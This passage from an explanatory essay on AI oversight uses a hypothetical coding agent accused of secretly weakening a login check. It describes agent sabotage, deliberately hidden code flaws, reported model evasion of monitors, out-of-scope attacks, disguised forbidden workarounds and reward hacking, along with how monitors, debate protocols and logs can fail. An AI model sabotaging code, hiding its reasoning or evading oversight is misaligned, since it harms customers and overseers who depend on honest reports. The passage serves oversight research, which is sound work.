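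An accused agent may also know things that the watchdog does not. If the coding agent put a hole in the login check on purpose, it knows where the hole is and can build a long defence around it. To the manager, this looks the same as an obfuscated argument, though strictly it isn't one, because one of the debaters could locate the error. Unlike with an obfuscated argument, questioning may help, since the watchdog can read the agent's transcript or cross-examine a copy from the time when it wrote the code. An accidental hole may leave nothing to find in the agent's transcript or memory, so a long defence of an honest mistake could be harder to break than a long defence of sabotage.

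### Hidden errors in the login dispute

The physics debates involved no accusations, so we can only infer how far the problem extends to disputes that do. Of the watchdog's three claims, the claim about the act is the least exposed to this problem. Whether the agent removed the expiry test from the login function depends on two versions of one file, and neither party can make an argument about that long enough to hide anything.

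The defence has more room to hide the decisive step than the accuser does. The agent has to show that no route lets in a person with an expired passcode, and it might support this with several thousand claims about the order in which forty files run when a server is slow and a customer has just reset a password. The watchdog may have seen similar rewrites go wrong and have good reason to think this one does too, but be unable to find the combination that fails. The manager would then dismiss a true accusation. A dishonest watchdog has less room because the manager can ask it to name the circumstances and try to log in herself. If she gets in, she can confirm the accusation without checking the agent's claims.

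Claims about purpose are the most exposed, and both sides can exploit this. Suppose the watchdog offers twenty independent clues that the agent meant to weaken the check. It says each is 25% more likely to appear if the agent is guilty, when in fact each is equally common among innocent agents. If the manager initially thinks sabotage is 1% likely and believes the watchdog, her estimate rises to about 47%. An innocent agent can dispute any one clue, but such a small exaggeration is hard to disprove. Even if the agent disproves one, her estimate falls only to 41%. The error is spread over all the clues, so the debate has no single decisive step to examine. A guilty agent can do the same in reverse by making each clue look slightly more innocent than it is.

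The manager could decline to rule, which would protect her from upholding a claim she does not understand. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes experiments in which a debate could end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, partly to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments. But if she holds the change back whenever a debate ends undecided, a dishonest watchdog can block good work without proving anything. A guilty agent could exploit the opposite rule, getting its change through by making its defence too long to settle.

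### How common such arguments are

The claim that debaters can produce obfuscated arguments at will has more support from theory than from experiment. Barnes told Filan that her team had not shown it robustly. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could become good at it with practice. She thought she might notice something wrong in a question about mechanics, where arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A reader of the 2020 report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically and that AI models might be better than people at hiding errors.

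Some readers of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, suspected that the trick is rarely available. One pointed out that the liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims, which is easy with prime factors but may be difficult elsewhere, and that most lies may soon lead to contradictions. Someone replied that a weaker version of the problem is common. Whenever somebody asks for the best of something, a debater can offer the best it has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up something better. In most such cases, the opponent can win if it gets more time or computing power. With RSA-2048, extra effort achieves almost nothing until it produces a factor. Finding a hole in the login code probably falls between these two cases. More searching will usually improve the watchdog's chances, but a flaw that depends on a rare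 coincidence of timing could still escape a long search.

The post proposes testing whether a debater knows what it claims to know. In the factoring example, the honest debater could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of its opponent whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, it has claimed knowledge that it lacks. The company could also plant a hole in a copy of the new login code and ask a fresh copy of the agent to vouch for the code. But the planted question has to look just like a real one, and the post describes problems where it is too hard to produce even one question with a known answer. Another reader objected that the copy could say that it did not know. The reply conceded that this answer would count against the debater only if the planted question was about as hard as the real one, and that nobody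 had found a useful way to formalise that.

Recent experiments provide only indirect evidence on this question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using another model's verdicts as the reward. When they trained a single model to satisfy the judge, its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's ratings kept rising. When two models debated, accuracy and ratings rose together. If obfuscated arguments were easy to learn and reliably won debates, accuracy might have fallen here too. But an answer to a mathematics problem usually offers much less opportunity for deception than 60,000 lines of code.

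Guan and Hou got a worse result in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained language models under the rules of prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed these rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to keep hidden errors from winning. The tasks involved reasoning about long texts and had answers the researchers could verify. The models did not learn to argue truthfully. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, the model that assigns probabilities to the other side's subclaims, and others settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. These failures show how hard it can be to train models to use such rules as intended, but not how often a debater would hide an error that its opponent could not find.

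## Debate rules meant to defeat hidden errors

An argument with a hidden error wins under the older rules because the challenger has to name the false step and cannot. One remedy is to make the other side write out every step, so that a patient challenger can always find the false one. Another is to let the challenger claim that an argument is probably wrong without saying where.

### Writing out every step

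Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried the first remedy in doubly-efficient debate, so called because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs an unrealistic amount of computation. They assume that a person with unlimited patience could settle the question by following written instructions. Some steps are mechanical, while others need human judgment, such as deciding whether a comment in the code is misleading. As with the ledger of a million logins, the first debater writes down the result of every step. Its opponent does the same work and points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

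If the instructions take *T* steps, each honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* operations, but the number of human judgments the judge must supply doesn't grow with *T*. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because a false conclusion needs at least one false step, and that step is written out where the opponent can find it by carrying out the instructions once.

People don't always agree, so a second version of the rules allows their judgments to vary. In one example, a debater reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The debater leaves out one study, claiming that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

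This version works only if small shifts in people's judgments don't change the final answer much. A number *K* limits how far the answer can move, and the judge's work grows with *K*². Even with *K* = 1, the published rules require the raters' verdict to match the debater's figure to within one part in 600. By my arithmetic, that takes about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. These constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would need far smaller ones.

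The main limitation is that someone must be able to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. For software, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues later acknowledged, the coding debater would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Suppose the login agent needs three claims for each of its 60,000 lines. A watchdog that takes a second per claim could check all 180,000 in 50 hours, or in half an hour with a hundred copies sharing the work, and the manager would still read only one disputed step. So for act and effect, the length of the argument may be manageable. But if the agent's only evidence that a design is safe is long experience with similar code, it may have no such argument to write. Purpose is harder still, because nobody has a step-by-step method for working out from a transcript what the agent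 intended.

The proofs also assume that both debaters can accurately predict how a person would judge each step. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects to a different assumption, that the two models are equally able and one of them is truthful. It therefore studies proofs by a single model for computations that include human judgments. This approach would suit a company whose watchdog is much weaker than the agent it monitors, although the judge would still need to be able to test the model's argument by asking questions.

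### Doubting an argument without finding the error

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, branching arguments of recursive debate but gives the debaters different jobs. The prover makes the case, and the estimator says how likely each part of it is to be true. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised in July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true. The estimator gives the probability that it is.
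2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right. It then offers a few subclaims, with a rule for working out the main claim from them.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including the chance that several are false together.
4. A computer draws a set of true-or-false answers from those probabilities and applies the rule. On average, the prover gains if the result departs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
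5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the next one in dispute. This continues until they reach a subclaim the judge can check. Her ruling decides the last and largest reward.

The prover has to find a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, so the estimator never has to find the false subclaim. Suppose the agent's defence has 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The watchdog no longer has to guess, because it can say without contradiction that the defence as a whole is false and that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true. If the agent picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99, which is zero.

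### Stability, with numbers

An honest prover can still lose if its argument is delicate. Suppose the argument rests on 100 subclaims, all of them true. An estimator can insist that one is false while giving each only a 1% chance of being false, and the prover will struggle to show that any single probability is far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion.

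Let *z* be the true answers to the subclaims, and let *D* be the rule that turns them into a conclusion. Let *z*′ be a set of answers drawn so that each one is wrong with probability at most *ε*, however the errors coincide. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*,

*P*[*D*(*z*′) ≠ *D*(*z*)] ≤ *ρε*.

A small *ρ* means a sturdy argument. In Li and colleagues' example of 99 published papers, *ρ* is about 4 if 66 support the claim, because about a quarter of those 66 would have to fail to overturn it. If only 50 support the claim, *ρ* is 50. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 subclaims, *ρ* is 100.

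For a worked example, return to the 40 expired passcodes that the agent blamed on clock differences between servers. Suppose it offers six pieces of evidence, each simple enough for the manager to check, and any four would establish the claim. Three pieces have to fail to overturn it, so *ρ* is 6/3, or 2. The rules then multiply the first reward by 1/4, the consistency reward by 1/2 and the last reward by 1. The agent is the prover and the watchdog is the estimator. The table gives the agent's average rewards:

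| Situation | First estimate | Consistency | Manager's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true; watchdog says 100% throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Claim true; watchdog says 20%, then accepts all six pieces | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Claim true; watchdog says 20%, then 60% for each piece | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Claim false; three pieces are false, nobody knows which, and the watchdog says 0%, then 50% for each piece | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

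The rewards are zero-sum, so the watchdog does worse by denying a true claim. If it gives the claim a 20% probability and then accepts the evidence, it contradicts itself. To stay consistent, it must lower its probabilities for the pieces of evidence to at most 60% on average, and the manager's check exposes the gap. When the claim is false and the errors are hidden, the agent gains nothing.

Now suppose the claim needs all six pieces and the rewards stay the same. The watchdog can report a probability of 0 for the true claim and 5/6 for each piece. The agent then earns only 1/6, less than the 1/4 it would get from an honest watchdog, so the watchdog does better by lying. With 100 necessary pieces, the agent would earn 0.01, which is hard to tell from the zero a liar earns. Setting *ρ* to 100 would make honesty the watchdog's best policy again, but the reward an honest agent can count on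 would fall to 1/10,000.

The main theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on the prover's average reward. Let *d* be the number of levels of subclaims. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is *ρ*-stable, it can secure an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. If a prover gives the right main answer on only a fraction *a* of questions, some estimator can limit its average reward to *a*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*, where more computation by the estimator can make *η* arbitrarily small. Only the lower bound requires stability. A prover maximizing its reward should therefore answer truthfully whenever it has a stable argument.

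With *q* subclaims per level, the estimator's computation in the proof grows as 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The method can therefore use only a few subclaims at a time. An earlier version of the theorem, which defined stability through conditional probabilities, was wrong. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error.

The estimator also needs to know roughly what the prover knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked in the comments what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the method assumes the two models are similar and lets the estimator see the prover's thoughts or context. Otherwise, an agent that deliberately hid a hole in the login code might present a defence that the watchdog sees no reason to doubt.

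Barnes was impressed by the proof, but wrote in the same discussion that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She did not think the method solved her original examples. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so her worry had always been how to recognise honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. She also said that stability ruled out arguments that fail if any step fails. The revised definition allows such arguments, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward becomes tiny.

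### Who should have to prove what

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Their rules reject an unstable argument even if it is correct. Rejecting the coding agent's case for letting its change go live is safe, but rejecting the watchdog's case against the agent may let a weakened login check through.

The rest of this analysis is my inference from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, since they do not discuss accusations. If the watchdog must prove guilt, it is the prover and the accused is the estimator. An innocent agent can then resist a long, obscure accusation by giving sensible probabilities, without having to find the false step. However, the manager wrongly dismisses true accusations when the watchdog has only a delicate argument for them. If the accused must prove innocence, the roles are reversed. A guilty agent can no longer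 win by hiding the decisive step, but an innocent agent with a delicate defence loses.

The agent has more to prove than the watchdog. The watchdog can show with a single login that expired passcodes work. The agent, to show that they never work, must rule out every route, so the *ρ* of its argument is as large as the number of routes.

Suppose 90 of every 100 accusations are true. A watchdog with a true accusation has a stable argument for it 80% of the time, an innocent agent has a stable defence 40% of the time, and false arguments always fail. If the watchdog must prove guilt, the manager dismisses 18 true accusations and upholds no false ones. If the accused must prove innocence, she upholds six of the ten false accusations and dismisses no true ones. The second rule makes fewer mistakes here, but it condemns most of the innocent agents.

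I think the manager should assign the burden of proof separately for each claim. Before the new code goes live, the agent should have to prove that it doesn't let in people with expired passcodes. If the agent is innocent and fails, the company loses some time and may need to have the code rewritten. Before the company treats the agent as a saboteur, the watchdog should have to prove that the agent acted on purpose, because a mistaken finding would discredit everything else the agent has written. This will leave some guilty agents at work, but the disputed change will not go live.

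Making the agent prove the effect would also give it a reason to write code that is easy to defend. It could send every login through one short function, so that its case no longer depends on forty files. It could also supply tests, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for code review, so that the code is probably sound even if the reviewer doubts any one test. But ten tests run on a server whose clock is wrong may all give wrong results, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can tell when pieces of evidence are independent. More tests help prove the effect only if they cover different ways the code could fail.

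### One grave accusation

The theorem is about average rewards over many questions and doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in any particular debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of result. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it works.

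The sketch assumes that the debate rules prevent obfuscated arguments from winning, and names prover-estimator debate as the leading candidate. It also assumes that the arguments are stable, but Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to support this and leave the space for evidence blank. In their account, an unstable question gets no answer. They also note that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, does not catch a debater who uses a word differently in different subclaims, as the watchdog did with "expired". They do not think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

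Even if everything worked, the agent would make mistakes at some small rate *ε*. Buhl and colleagues accept this because they choose a low-stakes setting, where serious harm requires many bad actions. The agent works in an isolated datacentre, which the company resets after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in that time and *ε* is 0.5%, about 50 of them will be bad. If sabotage needs 200 bad actions, the company has a wide margin, even if every mistake is as harmful as possible.

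This reasoning does not fit a single grave accusation. One wrong dismissal is enough to release the weakened login check to every customer, and later training cannot undo a break-in. A 0.5% error rate also does not mean that this verdict has a 99.5% chance of being right, because the average covers many easy questions and a disputed accusation is likely to be hard. Buhl and colleagues also consider a scheming agent whose harmful outputs occur exactly where the judges cannot catch them. They say that two of their four main claims fail when a few errors can do great harm: that the error rate will hold steady in use, and that the setting can tolerate it.

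Their plan checks important research papers with several debates and uses a paper only if it passes them all. The manager could do the same with the login code. But if the same two models argue from the same records, they may repeat the same mistake, so five favourable verdicts could provide little more evidence than one. She would gain more by holding the change back, because a wrong verdict would then cause a delay, and she could reverse it when better evidence arrives. The guarantee suits a stream of small accusations about reversible edits much better than a decision to release code or trust an agent with more power.

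### Tests with language models

The case for doubly-efficient debate rests on proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a computer to check a version of one proof, which is good evidence for the mathematics but doesn't show how language models would behave. Guan and Hou describe their failed training runs as the first full test of prover-estimator debate.

Guan and Hou used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and stronger models judged the debates. The estimator trained after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover's latest arguments. In the main run with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clearly improving, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate with the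 three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave each subclaim a probability near 50%, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the problem comes from a mismatch between the rules' incentives and what training teaches, and that small models do not fully explain it. Their experiment cannot settle this, partly because they kept the debates shallow to save computing power. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 training rounds. They also trained the estimator directly to give accurate probabilities instead of using the theorem's zero-sum reward.

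Guan and Hou did not test whether the rules stop arguments with hidden errors from winning. None of the debates contained an error planted for that purpose, and they did not measure obfuscation. They plan to run that test last, once the models can learn to hold an ordinary debate.

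## What logs, transcripts and execution traces can settle

A debate can narrow the dispute, but it has to end in something the manager can check. In the login dispute, that is usually an entry in a record, such as the code's version history, the login log or the transcript of what the agent wrote and did. The agent and the watchdog can describe these records however they like unless a rule requires them to cite a particular entry for each claim.

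### Citations that a program can check

Debates about reading passages raise the same problem, because the debaters have the passage and the judge does not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters marked their quotations, and a program labelled each one verified if it matched the story's wording exactly, apart from small differences in formatting, and unverified if it did not. The program ignored anything in ordinary quotation marks. The judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) were told to distrust quotations in ordinary quotation marks as well.

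The same check works for logs. If the watchdog claims that the agent removed the expiry test at 14:05, it has to cite an entry in the version history and quote the deleted line. A program confirms that the entry exists and that the text, time and account match the claim, and the manager sees the result beside the claim. If the citation fails, she can disregard the claim without understanding the code. Some claims summarize many entries, for example that the agent opened the login file eleven times. No single entry can confirm such a claim, so the program should count the entries itself.

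Passages that AI models quote from a record need to be checked. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three models read the records of coding agents' runs, answered questions about them and quoted the passages they relied on. Depending on the model, between 4% and 15% of the quoted passages were not in the records. A program labelled each passage by its author. Only 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' citations rested on anything other than the agent's own words, and the models overestimated these shares by 18 to 55 percentage points. The manager should therefore check both that each quoted entry exists and who wrote it. "Expiry test passed" is much better evidence in a test server's log than in the agent's progress report.

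### True quotations, false impressions

A verified citation can still mislead. Suppose the agent wrote, "I should find out whether the expiry test is redundant." The watchdog quotes only the last five words, "the expiry test is redundant", and says that the agent had already decided this. The words match, so the program passes them. The agent can also mislead by quoting a test in which the system refused an expired passcode and leaving out ten others in which it let the person in.

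The program can reduce the first problem by showing the manager the whole sentence and a few entries on either side. It could reduce the second by listing every run of the same test. But often only the opponent will know which other entries matter, so the judge still depends on the opponent to point them out.

### What the records settle about act and effect

It helps if the parties agree in advance on what would settle a claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that a claim should name the policy at issue, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose a company claims that its agent always followed a policy. One authenticated violation contradicts the claim. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied.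 If the auditor has neither, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The version history can settle who made the change in the login dispute, as long as the manager is sure nobody else used the account that submitted it. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's log lists three emails to outsiders, but the mail server shows four from the same account. A person who shares the account may have sent the fourth, so the auditor cannot attribute it to the agent.

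The effect may be missing from the logs because nobody tried an expired passcode during the trial. Running the code can produce the missing evidence. Each side can submit login attempts, and a program that neither side controls can run them on copies of the old and new systems. Both systems are needed because the agent claims that everyone who can log in now could also log in before. If the old system refuses an attempt and the new one accepts it, the watchdog is right. If 10,000 attempts give the same result on both systems, the agent's claim is more plausible but remains undecidable under Zhao's rule, unless the attempts cover every route.

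According to Zhao, even complete records cannot show what the person who approved an email intended. With an AI agent, the company has further evidence of intention. It can often read what the model wrote while deciding what to do, and it can rerun the model from the same point.

### Written reasoning as evidence of purpose

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that this can be useful because a model's actions alone may not show whether it did poor safety research on purpose or lacked the ability to do better. In the login dispute, a chain-of-thought line such as "remove the expiry test so that my old passcode keeps working" would be strong evidence of intent.

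A model's reasoning can also show that it knew about a rule. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security challenges. In a set of runs chosen because they were likely to go out of bounds, Astra always considered the permitted scope in its reasoning, but often attacked targets outside that scope. An agent with such a transcript could not plausibly claim that it never thought about the limits. But Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions.

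The manager learns less if the reasoning contains nothing incriminating, because a model may construct a justification afterwards. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports comprehensive tests of whether written reasoning reflects the actual reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that even good results on such tests would not show that a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reach correct answers through invalid written reasoning, especially on harder problems. According to its review of earlier work, most current frontier models are fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. But models penalized in training for bad reasoning can learn to cheat while their written reasoning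 looks harmless.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes commit sabotage without OpenAI's internal monitors detecting it. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

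Astra was also harder to monitor in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything. Most of the difference came from its shorter, sometimes empty reasoning. But in two sets of tests where the testers had changed something that shifted Astra's answers, the difference remained even when Astra wrote more. Its reasoning in those tests gave what looked like an independent justification. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not think this wording necessarily shows deliberate concealment. The login agent's explanation that it was reorganizing the files would sound much the same whether or not it was honest.

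Suppose the manager initially puts the chance of sabotage at 10%, and innocent agents never write anything incriminating. If half of guilty agents write something incriminating, finding nothing in the transcript lowers her estimate to about 5%. If only a tenth do, it lowers her estimate to about 9%. As models write down less of their reasoning, a clean transcript becomes weaker evidence of innocence, but an explicit admission would still be strong evidence of guilt. The trend could continue. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend Astra's architecture until nobody could read their models' reasoning. OpenAI, however, is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning text.

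### Running the agent again

Instead of relying on what the agent wrote, the company can go back to a point in the run and see what the agent usually does from there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used this method to find where coding agents go wrong. Let *h*ₜ be everything that happened up to step *t*, and let *B* be the number of steps the agent is allowed. The prefix value is the chance that the agent would succeed if it continued from there:

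*V*(*h*ₜ) = *P*(success | *h*ₜ, with *B* − *t* steps left).

The drop at step *t* is *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ). In a failed run, the value starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the drops add up to that rate. A large drop marks a step where the agent lost much of its chance of success, even if an error message doesn't appear until much later.

To measure this, Shen and colleagues first recreated the computer's state at each step by repeating the recorded commands on a fresh copy. They dropped any run whose output or files differed from the record, which left 70 of 94 runs (74%). Most of the dropped runs contained outputs that change each time, such as random tokens. The researchers then let the agent continue eight times from each starting point: the beginning of the run and every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where the success rate fell sharply,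 they tested the steps in between, and they increased the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. They also looked for a point of no return, after which they could say with 95% confidence that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%.

The main agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and tried each of 150 software repair tasks eight times. Only 21 tasks were useful, because the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on the rest. The final set had 47 failed runs, which took 15,576 continuations, about 331 per run.

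In one run, the agent was repairing a plotting library. When the run was continued 32 times from the end of step 5, the agent succeeded 9 times. At step 6, it decided that the fault was in a different part of the code and searched for a file there. In 32 continuations from that point, it never succeeded. The search was harmless and no error message appeared, but the agent had committed to the wrong diagnosis. In other runs too, the largest drop in the success rate usually came early, and at 81% of the steps where it occurred, the agent was only reading something.

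In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half the loss. In simulations, the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Some accusations may therefore have no decisive step to find in a debate, because many small choices produced the outcome.

The measurements helped the agent. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting runs at the points their method chose would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on. But a prefix value describes one agent with a limited number of steps. Running out of steps caused 31% of the main agent's continuations to fail, and 58% of a second, smaller agent's. Both agents used models from the same family and worked on the same kind of task.

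Shen and colleagues studied failures of skill, but a company could use the same method to investigate an accusation. Suppose it restarts the login agent 32 times from just before the agent reads a complaint about customers getting locked out, and 32 times from just after. If the finished code accepts expired passcodes in 2 of the runs from before the complaint and 20 of the runs from after it, the complaint probably contributed to the change. This suggests that the agent was trying to help customers, though it may still have known that the change was forbidden.

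If an agent weakens the check in nearly every run, that rules out a random slip, but the agent may still be misunderstanding the task in the same way each time. The company can test for this by changing one fact, as Anthropic did when it investigated the malicious package on PyPI. For example, the company could add a clear note that expired passcodes must not work. An agent that had misunderstood should usually obey the note. If the agent still weakens the check and leaves this out of its summary, deliberate sabotage becomes more likely.

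Repeated trials are poor at ruling out rare behaviour. If the agent sabotages one run in 50, there is a 62% chance that 24 new runs will contain no sabotage. Trials also measure what the agent tends to do rather than what it did in the disputed run.

### AI judges of transcripts

The company could have another model read the transcript and find where the agent went wrong, without re-running anything. Shen and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on this task. They mixed the failed runs with ten successful ones as decoys and asked each model to identify the first mistake that led to failure, if there was one.

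| Judge | First agent: failed runs with no mistake found | First agent: successful runs flagged | Second agent: failed runs with no mistake found | Second agent: successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 15 of 60 | 3 of 10 |

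The GPT-6 judges missed almost no errors, but they flagged nearly every run. They were told to count a step as an error only if it contributed to a wrong outcome, so every flag on a successful run was false. Based on the first agent's figures, a flag from one of these judges would raise a 10% suspicion of error to only about 12%, though ten decoys are too few for a precise estimate.

The judges also disagreed about where the mistakes were. On the first agent's 57 transcripts, GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer 21 times, and GPT-5.5, o3 and GPT-6.1 Sol all agreed only 3 times. The two GPT-6 judges agreed 52 times, so the second adds little as a check on the first. Of the 162 steps the four judges named in failed runs, only 7 were where the agent's measured chance of success dropped most, and at 66% it did not drop at all. In the plotting example, three judges chose step 17, where the agent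 first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 chose step 49, a test that passed.

Claude Opus 5.5 and a human engineer read a subset of the transcripts and made far fewer false accusations. Claude flagged none of the ten decoys, and the engineer flagged one. But Claude found no mistake in 11 of 30 failed runs and the engineer found none in 7, and both too often chose steps where nothing was lost. Shen and colleagues note that two other 2026 benchmarks, Traverse and LongRCA, also found strong models poor at naming the exact step, although those benchmarks use people's or models' judgments as the reference.

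Models may do better when they have explicit rules to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk with a written procedure, producing 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one planted fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart.

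When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. That result is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs had faults, only about 55% of its flags would be right. The model also rarely noticed false promises in the replies. An even smaller model flagged every correct run.

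The two studies used different models and tasks, so they cannot show exactly why the results differ. But the support-desk judge had short transcripts and clear rules, while the coding judges had to work out which of dozens of reasonable-looking steps had caused a failure. The manager will probably get more help from a transcript reader by asking whether the agent ran the expiry tests before submitting the code than by asking where the agent went wrong.

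### What a usable record needs

All of this evidence depends on a complete record. Logs are commonly protected with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. This makes later changes visible, but it cannot show that everything was logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

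Dai and colleagues tested this by altering a harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of the 28 runs. Logs can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, left out some of the model's attempted commands in 19 of 28 runs. Careful reading did not reliably expose altered records. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while another flagged 85% of altered records and 42% of clean ones.

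For the login dispute, the log should contain the agent's inputs, commands, results and reasoning, much as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends. It should also contain the software versions, clock settings and random values needed to rerun the agent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) emphasizes writing each entry when the event happens rather than reconstructing it at the end.

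The accused AI must not be able to change the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that malicious tools can overwrite, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to deal with altered records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US standards agency's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents cannot easily tamper with. European law will require automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that the law does not specify which records settle a given claim.

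Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They built a separate ledger that records the messages between the harness and the model, as well as the programs and file changes on the computer. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the ledger with the harness's log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In another test, the harness reported to the model that a failing test had passed, so the recorded messages contained the same false result. The ledger still exposed the false report in all 11 cases because it had separately recorded the test program's failure code. The watchdog should also be unable to change this ledger.

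Both debaters need the same access to the record. A watchdog that sees only the agent's final report cannot challenge a missing step. The agent also needs the log so that it can supply the context when a quotation is misleading. Outside investigators often have less access than the developer. For example, Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 showed awareness of being tested instead.

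Giving both sides equal access to the log lets a guilty agent fit its story to it. The company can limit this by cross-examining an earlier copy of the agent and recording its answers before it shows both sides the whole log.

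## The Hugging Face investigation: altered records and lenient AI analysts

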